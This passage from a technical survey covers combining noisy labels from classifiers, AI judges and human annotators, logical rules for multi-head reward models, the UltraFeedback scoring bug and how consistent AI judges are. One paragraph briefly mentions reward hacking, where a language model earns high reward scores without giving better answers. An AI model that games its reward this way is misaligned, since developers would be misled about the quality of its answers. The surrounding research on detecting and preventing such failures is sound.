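Multiplying the two products that include the judge and dividing by the third leaves the square of the judge's reliability: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The judge's reliability is therefore 0.8 (90% accuracy), the classifier's is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 (80%), and the filter's is 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4 (70%).

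These accuracies determine how much weight each vote gets. If the judge votes "unsafe" and the other two vote "safe", a majority vote gives "safe". If safe and unsafe answers are equally common, the label model computes a 49% chance that the answer is unsafe, because the judge's vote carries almost as much weight as the other two combined. A developer could send such an answer to a person for review.

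With more than three sources, Fu and colleagues repeat the calculation for every group of three and take the mean or median of the results. Their software estimated the accuracies 170 times faster on average than earlier systems, because the formula gives them directly and the earlier systems had to search for them.

Flipping the sign of every reliability would leave the products unchanged, so the mirror-image problem arises again. Researchers usually resolve it by assuming that most sources do better than chance.

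Dependent errors are harder to handle. In the example, independence implies that the classifier and the filter are both wrong on 6% of answers. Suppose they tend to be wrong on the same answers, so that both are wrong on 9%, while their individual accuracies stay the same. Their average product rises from 0.24 to 0.36, and the formula now puts the judge's accuracy at 83% and the classifier's at 87%, even though the judge is more accurate.

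### When one label is rare

The product formula can fail badly if a source errs more often on one label than on the other. Suppose 5% of answers contain self-harm instructions and three annotators always vote "no". Every pair always agrees, so all the average products are 1. The formula therefore gives each annotator perfect reliability, even though all three missed every answer that contains instructions.

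*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) avoids this by using covariances, which measure whether two sources' votes rise and fall together. Let q be the share of true cases a source catches minus its false-alarm rate, and let b be the share of items that are truly "yes" minus the share that are truly "no". If the sources' errors are independent, the covariance of two sources' votes is (1 − b²) × q₁ × q₂. An annotator who always votes "no" catches no true cases and raises no false alarms, so q is 0. Every covariance involving that annotator's votes is therefore also 0, and the method correctly finds that the votes carry no information.

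If b is unknown, the same approach can estimate it from groups of three sources. This gives a separate miss rate and false-alarm rate for each source, which the soft-logic method does not provide. More than half of the sources must have q above zero, and the errors must be independent within every group of three.

### Votes on related labels

All these methods need sources that vote on the label the developer wants. *Creating Training Sets via Weak Indirect Supervision* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. Suppose a developer wants to label animals as dog, wolf, cat or lion but has no classifier for any of these. The developer does have one classifier that separates the dog family from the cat family, and another that separates domestic animals from wild ones. Neither can vote for "dog", but of the four options, only a dog is both domestic and in the dog family.

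If the family classifier is right 90% of the time, the domestic classifier is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent and the four animals are equally common, then votes for "dog family" and "domestic" imply:

- dog: 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%
- wolf: 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%
- cat: 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%
- lion: 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%

Zhang and colleagues handle the general case with a label graph, which records how each wanted label relates to each label that the sources can vote for. There are four possible relations, shown here for the wanted label "dog":

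| Relation of "dog" to the source's label | Example of a source's label | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | Cat family | Penalty if the item is a dog and in the cat family |
| Overlapping | Black animal | Bonus if the item is a dog and black |
| Subsuming (broader) | Husky | Penalty if the item is a husky but not a dog |
| Subsumed (narrower) | Domestic animal | Penalty if the item is a dog but not domestic |

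The model has three layers. The bottom layer contains the sources' votes, which are the only part anyone observes. The middle layer contains a hidden yes or no for each label the sources can vote for, such as whether the animal is a husky. The top layer is the hidden label the developer wants. Accuracy weights connect the votes to the middle layer, and the penalties and bonuses connect the middle layer to the top. Penalties and bonuses also connect labels within the middle layer, so two sources that vote for mutually exclusive labels conflict even if neither label is the one the developer wants.

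The training procedure learns the weight of each relation along with the accuracies, choosing the weights that make the observed votes most probable, as in data programming. A penalty with a weight of 3 makes a combination about 5% as probable as it would otherwise be, so the relations are soft, like the weighted rules in R²-Guard.

### Results with and without detailed relations

Zhang and colleagues created 100 small tasks from a document collection and 100 from an image collection. Each task had eight labels from an existing hierarchy. The sources could assign five of these labels, and the model had to infer the other three. Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on a commercial advertising system that needed three new product tags in each of two categories and already had classifiers and rules for five related tags.

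They compared their model with two simpler methods that used the same votes and the same graph. In one, a vote for any label counted equally for every wanted label that it did not exclude, and the majority won. The other estimated accuracies but distinguished only between exclusive and non-exclusive labels. The accuracy of the inferred labels was:

| | Majority vote | Exclusive or not | All four relations |
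|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 58.9% | 62.6% | 64.7% |
| Images | 46.9% | 53.7% | 56.2% |
| Ads for car accessories | 68.2% | 66.3% | 75.8% |
| Ads for furniture | 72.5% | 74.5% | 82.0% |

The full model was best every time, but on documents and images it beat the exclusion-only model by only 2 to 2.5 points. That is small compared with the standard deviation between tasks, which was 7 to 11 points. The gains on the ads were larger but came from only two tasks. The full model also added the middle layer, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from distinguishing four relations instead of two.

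Classifiers trained on the full model's labels were more accurate than the labels themselves, reaching 72.3% on documents and 58.4% on images. They still mislabeled more than a quarter of the documents. The method is useful when there are no other labels, but its labels would be a poor standard for correcting human ones.

### Labels that cannot be told apart

Even sources that never make a mistake sometimes can't separate two of the labels we want. If the sources can only vote "dog", no number of votes can show whether an animal is a husky or a bulldog, because both are kinds of dog.

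Zhang and colleagues prove that the model can distinguish two wanted labels if and only if they have different relations to at least one label that the sources can vote for. The proof requires a consistent graph, so A can't be broader than B, B broader than C, and C broader than A. It also requires that no source always supports the same wanted label. If the wanted labels are "dog" and "bird", for example, a source that can only choose between "husky" and "bulldog" is useless, while one that can vote "not a husky" may help. When the researchers deliberately violated the condition for distinguishing labels, performance fell by about 10 points.

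The test would be easy to apply to oversight data. Suppose a developer wants to separate self-harm instructions from stories that depict self-harm, but the available classifiers detect only "self-harm content" and "unsafe". Both wanted labels are narrower than both available ones, so the test fails. Because of the same gap, an annotator in the four-label example could overlook self-harm instructions without breaking a rule. Adding a classifier for step-by-step instructions would fix this, since that label is broader than "self-harm instructions" and excludes stories that contain no step-by-step instructions.

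Passing the test shows only that the votes contain some information about the difference, so the labels may still be inaccurate. A poor classifier for step-by-step instructions might supply very little of that information. The model also assumes that exactly one wanted label applies to each item, so a developer would need to add an option such as "neither" for items that fit none of the labels.

### Constrained labelling

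Arachie and Huang's *Constrained Labeling for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2021) estimates labels from each source's expected error rate, without modelling how the votes arise. It looks for labels that would make every source wrong at exactly its expected rate. If a source marks ten answers as unsafe and has an expected error rate of 20%, the labels for those ten answers must add up to 8, where 1 means unsafe and 0 means safe. Each source adds one such equation. The algorithm starts from random labels and adjusts them until they fit all the equations as well as possible.

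An exact copy of a source adds the same equation again, so it doesn't change which labels are allowed. In a majority vote, the source would count twice. Arachie and Huang demonstrated this with 100 artificial items and 100 copies of one source, which they gradually replaced with different random sources. The error of their labels approached zero, while the majority vote barely improved. However, they calculated the sources' error rates from the true labels, and 100 independent equations are enough to determine 100 unknown labels exactly. In practice, there are far more items than sources, and the developer has to estimate the error rates or use one guess for all sources.

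Logical rules would be easy to add to this approach. A developer could require that the value for "self-harm instructions" never exceed the value for "self-harm content" on the same answer, which would rule out some labels that the error rates alone allow.

### Weaver

More recently, *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) applied weak supervision to the models that score chatbot answers. Its system, Weaver, combines up to 33 verifiers (reward models and AI judges). In the main experiment, the language model Llama 3.3 70B answered each question 100 times, and Weaver had to pick a correct answer. The questions covered mathematics, science and other academic subjects, and each had a known correct answer.

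The verifiers give scores on different scales, so Weaver converts each score to a number between 0 and 1 and then to a yes or no. It uses correct labels for about 1% of the questions to choose the cut-off and to estimate how often answers are correct. It then drops verifiers that vote the same way almost every time, unless correct answers are so common or so rare that such votes could be accurate. For the remaining verifiers, it finds the rates of correct "yes" and "no" votes that best fit how often each pair agrees, and picks the answer most likely to be correct.

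Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average accuracy of 87.7% on four tests. Taking the model's first answer gave 68.4%, and taking its most common answer gave 72.2%. A perfect verifier would have reached only 91.9%, because sometimes none of the 100 answers was correct. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 86.7%.

Weaver's published average is probably too high. Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, ran Weaver's published code and found errors in the published results. They report an accuracy of 64.1% instead of 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. That correction lowers Weaver's average to about 85.7%, slightly below o3-mini's.

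Weaver's calculation assumes that the verifiers' errors are conditionally independent. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that converting scores to votes and dropping uninformative verifiers made the verifiers' outputs less correlated, but they don't model any dependence that remains. Dropping verifiers also raised the average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2% in one comparison. Testing for conditional independence requires looking at correct and incorrect answers separately. Lee and colleagues did this with Weaver's data and still found large correlations between reward models. Each new verifier also helped less as the group grew, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

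Weaver's filter does not work everywhere. In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026) used Weaver to combine small programs, written by a language model, that checked whether a room or poster design matched its description. The method failed with Weaver's own filter, so they used about ten designs with human labels to remove the worst programs. After that, Weaver generally did better than a majority vote or the best single program. They needed the human labels because a verifier can vote "yes" a reasonable share of the time and still be wrong too often to help.

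### FUSE

FUSE does the same job as Weaver without any correct labels. It builds on the covariance method of Jaffe and colleagues. Their way of combining votes did worse than averaging the verifiers' scores in 7 of 10 settings on Weaver's data. Lee and colleagues attribute this to dependent errors, so FUSE tries to reduce the dependence before combining the votes.

FUSE can do this because independent errors produce a detectable pattern in the votes. For any three verifiers, it subtracts each verifier's average vote from its vote on each answer, multiplies the three differences, and averages the product over all answers. It then divides this average by the covariance of two of the verifiers' votes. If errors are independent within every group of three, the result depends only on the third verifier's quality and on how common correct answers are, so it should be the same whichever two verifiers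 the third is grouped with. FUSE chooses the cut-offs that turn scores into votes so that these results vary as little as possible.

A large variation proves that the errors are dependent, but a small one does not rule out dependence. Verifiers that always gave identical votes would show no variation, so this check cannot detect errors shared by every source.

FUSE next estimates each verifier's miss and false-alarm rates. It then calculates the probability that an answer is correct for every group of three verifiers (5,456 groups for 33 verifiers), averages these probabilities, and fits a weighted combination of the original scores to the averages. FUSE requires independence only within each group of three, while Weaver assumes it across all the verifiers.

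Lee and colleagues compared the methods on Weaver's data, with labels for 5% of the questions available to Weaver and none to FUSE:

| Test | Most common answer | Plain average of scores | Weaver | FUSE | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 47.4% | 60.1% | 66.4% | 66.8% | 81.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.5% | 57.6% | 64.1% | 64.4% | 75.3% |
| MATH500 | 82.4% | 92.4% | 93.4% | 92.8% | 98.6% |
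| MMLU | 84.1% | 92.4% | 94.9% | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| MMLU Pro | 74.4% | 87.0% | 90.2% | 91.4% | 92.0% |

FUSE and Weaver performed almost equally well. On average, both beat the plain average by about 4 points, and the plain average beat picking the most common answer by about 10. Most of the improvement over picking the most common answer therefore came from using many verifiers, and a smaller part came from estimating their reliability.

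When a smaller model wrote the answers, FUSE was 9 points better than Weaver on MATH500 but 7 points worse on GPQA. On 649 very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with seven verifiers, FUSE chose a correct answer 54.3% of the time, while random choice did so 52.1% of the time, a difference of about 14 questions. Weaver chose correctly 51.2% of the time. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, where the verifiers were similar in quality and nearly independent, FUSE only matched the plain average at 63.8%.

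Weaver and FUSE both use many sources to judge only whether an answer is correct, and neither uses logical rules among different concepts. Their results are evidence that agreement among sources can reveal which ones to trust, but not that exclusion or subsumption can. The results also come from questions with definite answers, and "Is this response harmful?" may not have one.

### A human label as one more vote

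Weak supervision, like the soft-logic method, can treat a human label as one more fallible vote, whereas developers usually treat it as the truth and measure AI judges against it. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues point out that a labelling function can always encode a manual annotation. The function returns the person's label for each answer the person read and abstains on the rest. Lee and colleagues suggest using FUSE to find errors in benchmark answer keys and to rank expert labellers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues suggest using Weaver to improve feedback labels for reasoning and mathematics.

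Suppose an annotator marks an answer as safe and three AI judges mark it as unsafe. The annotator is right 90% of the time and each judge 80% of the time, and safe and unsafe answers are equally common. If all the errors are independent, the odds that the answer is unsafe are 4 × 4 × 4 to 9, a probability of 88%, so the human label is probably wrong. If the judges always make the same mistakes, their three votes count as one, the odds fall to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%, and the human label should stand. If the base rate of unsafe answers is only 5%, the probability that this one is unsafe is 27% even with independent judges.

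The votes can also show how reliable each annotator is, but only roughly if the annotator has labelled few answers. In the earlier example with three sources, suppose a person with 90% accuracy replaces the AI judge and labels only 100 answers, while the classifier and the filter label many thousands. The standard error of the person's estimated accuracy would be about 7 percentage points. It would be less than 1 point if the person labelled 10,000 answers. Treating all annotators as a single source would give a more stable estimate but hide the differences between them.

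Weaver and FUSE don't connect different concepts when they combine votes, so they would miss a conflict between a person's "full refusal" label and two AI judges' votes for "self-harm instructions". A label graph like the one in Weak Indirect Supervision would count the judges' votes as evidence against the refusal label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested their graph with votes from classifiers and keyword rules, so its performance with human votes is unknown.

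## How can rules be built into a reward model with many heads?

Weak supervision applies rules to existing votes. A developer who trains a model with several heads can also apply the rules during training, so that the heads learn to give compatible outputs. This can make the model more accurate, but it can hide the contradictions that would have exposed a wrong label.

Suppose one head estimates the probability that an answer gives self-harm instructions (I) and another the probability that it has self-harm content (S). The rule that I implies S means S must be at least as probable as I, but for one answer the I head gives 0.8 and the S head gives 0.3. The developer could penalise such conflicts during training, add an output layer that makes them impossible, or calculate probabilities over only the combinations of labels that the rule allows.

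### Penalties for broken rules

A common penalty is the semantic loss, introduced by Xu and colleagues in 2018 and described in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026). It treats the heads as independent, adds up the probability of every legal labelling, and penalises the model if the total is low. In the example, the only illegal combination is I without S, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The legal combinations have the other 0.44, so the penalty is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If the S head had given 0.9, the penalty would be 0.08. The developer multiplies the penalty by a chosen weight and adds it to the ordinary training loss, which measures how well the heads fit the labels. Since the penalty uses only the heads' outputs, it also works on answers that nobody has labelled.

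The model can reduce the penalty by raising S or by lowering I. In the example, a training step pushes the S head up 1.5 times as hard as it pushes the I head down, because the S head's prediction of 0.3 is less confident than the I head's 0.8. The less confident head changes more, even when the other head is the one that is wrong.

Networks trained with a semantic loss still break rules. On two tests in *Constraints-Guided Diffusion Reasoner for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2025), only 70% and 55% of such a network's outputs satisfied the rules. These violations are a weakness in a finished product, but an auditor can at least see them.

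*Using Graphs of Classifiers to Impose Declarative Constraints on Semi-supervised Learning* (Bing, Cohen and Dhingra, 2017) describes a way for developers to write penalties as short logical rules. One rule penalises a classifier that puts an item in two exclusive classes. Another penalises a type mismatch, such as predicting that aspirin interacts with something without classifying that thing as a drug. The strength of the penalties matters a great deal.

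They tested the exclusion rule on scientific papers, along with rules of thumb, such as assuming that papers linked by citations share a topic. With every penalty applied in full, accuracy on one collection fell from 52.8% to 10.9%. When an automatic search chose how many examples each penalty should use, accuracy rose to 55.1%. The search dropped the exclusion rule on that collection but kept it for one of the classifiers on the two others. The rules of thumb may have caused most of the drop in accuracy, but the result suggests that even a correct rule needs tuning, which requires some labels the developer trusts.

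A wrong rule can make a network's outputs less consistent. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, language models wrote the rules, and one faulty rule lowered consistency by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rules that were too permissive did much less harm.

### An output layer that forbids violations

*Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2021) presents a method that makes violations of subsumption rules impossible. It distinguishes two kinds of conflict. A logical violation occurs when the narrower concept scores above the cut-off and the broader one does not. A hierarchy violation occurs whenever the narrower concept has the higher score. The earlier scores of 0.49 for self-harm instructions and 0.10 for self-harm content are a hierarchy violation but not a logical one.

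Their output layer gives each concept the highest score among its own and those of all narrower concepts. In the example, this raises S from 0.3 to 0.8 and leaves I at 0.8, so no cut-off can produce a "yes" for I and a "no" for S.

Lowering I to 0.3 would also have satisfied the rule, but the layer always keeps the narrower head's score and raises the broader one, in this case S. If the I head wrongly gives a harmless answer a high score, the layer copies the mistake to S and to every broader concept, such as "unsafe".

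The layer also needs its own training loss. Suppose an answer depicts self-harm without giving instructions, and the raw scores are 0.3 for I and 0.1 for S. The layer raises S to 0.3. Because S is still too low and its score now comes from the I head, ordinary training would push the I head up, although the correct label for I is "no", and leave the S head unchanged. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz avoid this by ignoring a narrower head's score in the broader concept's loss when the broader label is "yes" and the narrower one is "no". Training then pushes S up and I down. Without this change, the problem grows with the number of broader concepts. With ten, ordinary training could wrongly push the narrow head's score up to 0.91.

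An extended version handles rules with several conditions. For example, a developer could require that a full refusal of a harmful request count as an appropriate refusal. If the scores are 0.9 for "harmful request" and 0.7 for "full refusal", the layer gives "appropriate refusal" a score of at least 0.7, the smaller of the two. These rules can only add labels, so they cannot directly express "I excludes R", which would require removing one.

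Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz tested their models on 38 datasets and reported better results than the best earlier methods. They measured how well the models predicted the given labels, but did not test whether the models could find wrong ones.

### Probabilities over legal labellings only

The label relation graphs of Ding and colleagues handle exclusion as well as subsumption. The model multiplies the heads' probabilities to get a probability for each combination of labels, sets the illegal ones to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. In the running example:

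| Combination | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| S only | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| I only | 0.56 | 0 |

The probability of I is now 0.55 and the probability of S is 0.68. Unlike the output layer, this method adjusts the probabilities from both heads to satisfy the rule. With an exclusion rule, raw scores of 0.9 for instructions and 0.6 for a full refusal would become 0.78 and 0.13.

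The rules can also make the calculation smaller. Fifteen harm categories have 32,768 possible combinations of labels, but if the categories are mutually exclusive, only 16 are allowed, including "none of them".

If the developer softens the rule so that "I only" keeps 30% of its 0.56, the probabilities become 0.67 for I and 0.49 for S. Ding and colleagues compared the strict and soft versions on photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, using a concept hierarchy that was supposed to be correct. They replaced specific training labels with broader ones, such as "husky" with "dog". The soft version was 2 percentage points more accurate when they replaced 90% of the labels and 8 points more accurate when they replaced 99%. At 99%, the best setting let illegal combinations keep 67% of their probability.

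Their explanation is that the heads for specific concepts are inaccurate at first when they have few labels, and strict rules make it harder for the network to correct these early mistakes. Rare safety concepts such as self-harm instructions also have few labels, so soft rules might produce better heads even when the rules have no exceptions.

### Corrected outputs hide the conflict

An auditor who sees 0.8 for both I and S cannot tell whether the S head originally gave 0.8 or 0.3. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz prove that their layer's output never violates the hierarchy, so even heads that gave random scores would have a violation rate of zero after correction. The violation rate, which bounds the true error rate under the right conditions, is therefore useless if it is measured after the layer has corrected the scores.

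Rescaling the legal labellings loses the same information unless the developer saves it first. The 0.56 that the model discards in the example is a natural measure of conflict, and sorting answers by it would put the strongest contradictions at the top of a list for human review.

Raw scores are not enough to find mistakes if the heads were trained with the output layer. Suppose the correct answer for both I and S is "yes", and their raw scores are 0.8 and 0.3. The layer already outputs 0.8 for S, so training doesn't push the S head's raw score up. In one experiment, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz trained a small network on two classes of points, one of which contained the other. The score for the broader class came from the narrower class's head for 0%, 85% or 100% of the points in the narrower class, depending on how the classes were arranged. Where it did, a low raw score for the broader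 class was normal and didn't indicate a mistake.

Contradictory human labels cause a different problem. Suppose an annotator marked I as "yes" and S as "no". When the I head's score is higher than the S head's, the layer uses it for both outputs. The label for I pulls that score towards 1 and the label for S pulls it towards 0, so training on this record alone would settle on 0.5. The model would then look uncertain about the answer, although the 0.5 came from contradictory labels.

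A developer who wants to find errors should therefore check the human records against the rules before training anything. The developer can then train the heads without rules, have them predict answers they were not trained on, as in confident learning, and list where the raw predictions violate the rules. The developer can also compare these predictions with human labels for other concepts. For example, a human "full refusal" label conflicts with a predicted score of 0.95 for self-harm instructions, even if nobody answered the instructions question. After people have rechecked the suspicious records, the developer can train the final model with whichever form of the rules works best.

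This means training the heads twice. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz show that adding rules only after training can reduce accuracy, so the heads used for auditing may be less accurate than those in the final model.

### Current multi-head reward models

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* describes a reward model with several heads but no logical rules. One head learns an overall score from pairs of answers, using the Bradley-Terry model. A second part learns to predict ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. Both use the same internal representation and are trained together, but the pairs and the ratings can come from different answers.

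The aim was to prevent reward hacking, in which a language model learns to get high scores without giving better answers. The researchers trained reward models from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and used them to pick the best of up to 405 answers to unfamiliar kinds of request. A larger reward model trained on human preferences judged the picks. The jointly trained model beat all the alternatives. Combining separately trained overall and attribute models did worse than using an overall score alone, because the attribute model was weak. With joint training, a 7-billion-parameter model also outperformed a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same attribute ratings.

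The paper proves that if an answer's overall score is r, its average attribute score is at least c × r − ε, where c and ε are constants that depend on the data. The proof assumes that attribute ratings and overall preferences are positively correlated. The bound applies only to the average, so an answer can have a high overall score and a low correctness score without violating it.

Wang and colleagues trained their five-headed model, Multi-Head ProbeRM, in two stages. They first trained a model from the Qwen3 family on 95,017 pairs of answers to give an overall score, then froze it. Next they had GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash rate 18,800 answers on the five attributes, and trained five small heads on the average ratings. Each head is little more than a weighted sum of the frozen model's internal values.

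The larger version ranked pairs correctly 68.1% of the time on average across four tests and ran about 20 times as fast as a method that writes out its evaluation. The smaller version ranked 66.0% correctly and ran about 17 times as fast. When the researchers deliberately damaged one quality of an answer, the score from the head for that quality fell the most. The heads therefore seem to measure different things, which is necessary for conflicts between them to be meaningful.

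The training targets can also hide conflicts between raters. If one AI rater gives an answer 1 for accuracy and the other gives it 5, the target is 3, the same as if both had given it 3. A developer looking for bad labels would therefore need the two original ratings. Heads such as these would also suit the two-stage audit above, because developers can retrain them without retraining the large model.

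### Helpfulness and correctness are not bound by logic

Human ratings show that the relations among attributes are loose. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and said which of two answers was better and by how much. The strength of the preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings.

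There were still many exceptions. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. For example, both answers might deserve a 3 even though one is slightly better. Another 7.4% of samples showed no overall preference even though the helpfulness ratings differed by at least a point, probably because the annotators disagreed and their preferences averaged out. A check that treated every mismatch as an error would flag many defensible labels.

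Adding heads did not make this reward model more accurate either. A version trained on all five attributes scored 92.4 on a standard test, compared with 93.0 for one trained on helpfulness alone. The extra heads may still help people diagnose a bad answer, but these scores give no reason to expect them to improve the overall ranking.

Statistical relations can still be useful for filtering. *MAPES* (2026) removed pairs from UltraFeedback, a large dataset of AI-written ratings, if the chosen answer had a lower rating than the rejected one. It also removed incomplete and very long examples, and together these steps reduced the dataset from 55,000 pairs to 36,000. Filtering out the mismatched pairs is reasonable if most of them are mistakes, but if many are deliberate trade-offs between qualities, it removes the cases from which a model could learn those trade-offs.

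### The UltraFeedback bug

UltraFeedback also provides the best-documented case of a contradiction that exposed a serious labelling error. GPT-4 rated each answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, wrote a critique, and gave an overall score from 1 to 10. *UltraFeedback* (2023) trained one reward model on the average of the four ratings and another on the overall score, so the average and the overall score were alternative measures of quality.

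In November 2023, the data annotation company Argilla was preparing UltraFeedback to train a chatbot called Notus. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, staff sorted the chosen answers by overall score and noticed that some of the highest-scoring answers were bad. When they displayed the critiques next to the scores, they found answers that had scored 10 but had very negative critiques.

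Argilla developer dvsrepo (2023) reported the cause on the software site GitHub, in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*. A bug had turned scores of 1 or less into high ones, often 10. The developer had read a few hundred answers scored 10, and the critiques described most of them as useless.

To find the rest, Argilla used a program that estimates whether a text is positive or negative. About 1,800 records had a score of 10 but a clearly negative critique. Among the roughly 10,000 records with the highest scores, the correlation between score and positive sentiment was −0.60, so higher scores went with more negative critiques. In a much larger group that included lower scores, the correlation was +0.35. The sentiment program also made mistakes. It gave a 99% probability of "positive" to a critique whose complaint was that the answer contained no output, perhaps because the critique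 ended with polite advice.

A contradiction between the overall score and the critique therefore revealed the bug, and the attribute ratings were the remedy. Zephyr, an earlier chatbot trained on the same data, had used the overall score to choose the better answer. Argilla explains that Notus instead used the average of the four attribute ratings, which changed the chosen answer in about half of the cases.

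The bug cannot have caused most of those changes. Argilla had narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 of the dataset's more than 60,000 examples. Even if the chosen answer changed in all 2,000, they would account for only about one in 16 of the changes. A reviewer checking every mismatch between the overall score and the attribute ratings would have had to read about 30,000 pairs.

Many of the other mismatches were probably close calls. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) notes that GPT-4 often gave the chosen and rejected answers identical scores, and cites only 59–68% agreement between UltraFeedback's labels and human judgements. A critique that calls an answer useless is much stronger evidence against a score of 10 than a slightly lower average rating is.

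The repair changed half of the chosen answers but also had only a modest effect on the resulting chatbot's test scores. Notus differed from Zephyr only in its dataset. It beat a reference model in 91.4% of comparisons on one test, against 90.6% for Zephyr, and scored 7.30 out of 10 on another, against 7.34.

### When a mismatch reflects a choice of values

UltraFeedback's labels can also conflict with another score because the two reflect different priorities. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 conference paper, used reward models to rescore 500 random pairs. Two general-purpose scores agreed with UltraFeedback's choice 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but a safety head trained on other data agreed only 45.2% of the time. This is slightly but significantly below the 50% expected from guessing, and the paper takes it as a sign that the labels favour helpfulness when it conflicts with safety.

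The answer that the safety head scored higher lost only slightly more often than it won, so the 45.2% is weak evidence of a strong preference. Many of the 500 pairs presumably raise no safety issue, and on those the safety head's ranking means little. But the result shows why a mismatch with one attribute cannot serve as an error flag. A check against this safety head would have flagged 54.8% of the pairs, including many that were correct according to other reward models.

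For instance, one answer to a question about medication might give a full list of doses, and another might give less detail and recommend a pharmacist. A helpfulness head could score the first higher, and a safety head the second. As with the earlier disagreement over the meaning of "helpful", neither ranking is a mistake unless the developer's policy settles the matter. But under the earlier rule that self-harm instructions imply self-harm content, a "yes" for instructions and a "no" for content contradict each other whatever the developer's priorities.

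### A missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained reward heads under exclusion, subsumption or type rules, planted wrong labels in the training data, and counted how many the rules revealed. Existing studies measure how well constrained classifiers predict labels and how well multi-head reward models rank answers.

The nearest published work, *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), trains an AI judge so that its verdict on a whole set of rules fits its verdicts on the individual rules. Before training, the researchers ask the original judge about each rule separately, twice. They then reward the judge when its overall verdict is consistent with those answers. They also penalise changes in how it answers the separate questions, so that it doesn't become consistent by changing those answers instead. Their earlier attempt to train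 the judge to imitate consistent examples did not work well on new scenarios.

This method uses the judge's earlier answers as the standard, with no independent labels. If the original judge wrongly marks an answer as complying with a rule, training rewards an overall verdict that repeats the mistake, so the judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

An experiment on reward heads would need records that experts had already checked, so that the researchers knew which labels were wrong. They could flip some labels independently and, in a separate test, swap labels that people tend to confuse, such as violence and self-harm. They would then compare a general error detector with the same detector plus rules, letting each flag the same number of records. Counting rule violations alone would not show whether the rules had found errors that the detector would have missed.

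## Can consistency rules catch bad comparisons and unreliable AI judges?

Much oversight data consists of comparisons between two answers, and comparisons have logical rules of their own. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, study three of them:

- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- Order: the verdict on A and B is the same whichever answer comes first on the page.
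- Negation: a judge who picks A as the better answer picks B when asked which is worse.

*TrustJudge* (2025) adds a rule that connects comparisons to scores. An answer that scores 4 out of 5 should beat one that scores 3, and two answers with the same score should tie. The tie requirement is probably too strict, since HelpSteer2-Preference annotators often preferred one of two answers with the same helpfulness rating.

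### Which wrong comparisons create a cycle?

Suppose the correct ranking of three answers is A, B, C, and an annotator compares all three pairs but gets one of them wrong.

| Mistake | Recorded comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | B > A, B > C, A > C | A valid ranking: B, A, C |
| C over B | A > B, C > B, A > C | A valid ranking: A, C, B |
| C over A | A > B, B > C, C > A | A cycle |

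Of the three possible mistakes, only ranking the worst answer above the best creates a cycle, and that mistake is presumably the least likely. Even then, the cycle doesn't show which label is wrong, because reversing any one of the three labels would remove it.

Consistency rules can catch a larger share of mistakes in longer rankings. A single mistake creates a cycle unless it swaps two neighbours, which produces another valid ranking. The rules can therefore detect 6 of the 10 possible single mistakes with five answers, and 36 of 45 with ten. The mistakes they miss are still in the closest comparisons, where annotators make most of their mistakes.

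These figures assume that someone compares every pair. If a dataset has only one comparison per request, transitivity can't reveal any errors, because either verdict is a valid ranking of two answers. A developer could still check the order rule by asking for each comparison twice, once in each order.

### How consistent are AI judges?

Liu and colleagues tested ten language models as judges. They measured transitivity as the share of random five-item sets whose comparisons contained no cycle. Five items form ten pairs, so there are 1,024 possible combinations of verdicts, and only 120 of them contain no cycle. A judge that answered at random would therefore score about 12% on transitivity, and 50% on the order and negation rules.

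These are some of the results for judging which of two summaries was more coherent:

| Judge | Agrees with people | No cycle among five | Same verdict in both orders | "Better" and "worse" agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.6% | 95.1% | 59.9% | 51.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.3% | 82.5% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.8% | 91.0% | 76.1% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 72.7% | 93.1% | 72.8% | 84.9% |
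| Gemma-2-9B | 73.8% | 94.8% | 78.1% | 78.2% |

Transitivity is a poor guide to accuracy here. Mistral-7B had the fewest cycles of these five judges but agreed with people least often. A judge can even be perfectly transitive without reading the answers. If a program always presents the answers in the same order, a judge that always picks the first one in each pair will produce a ranking with no cycles.

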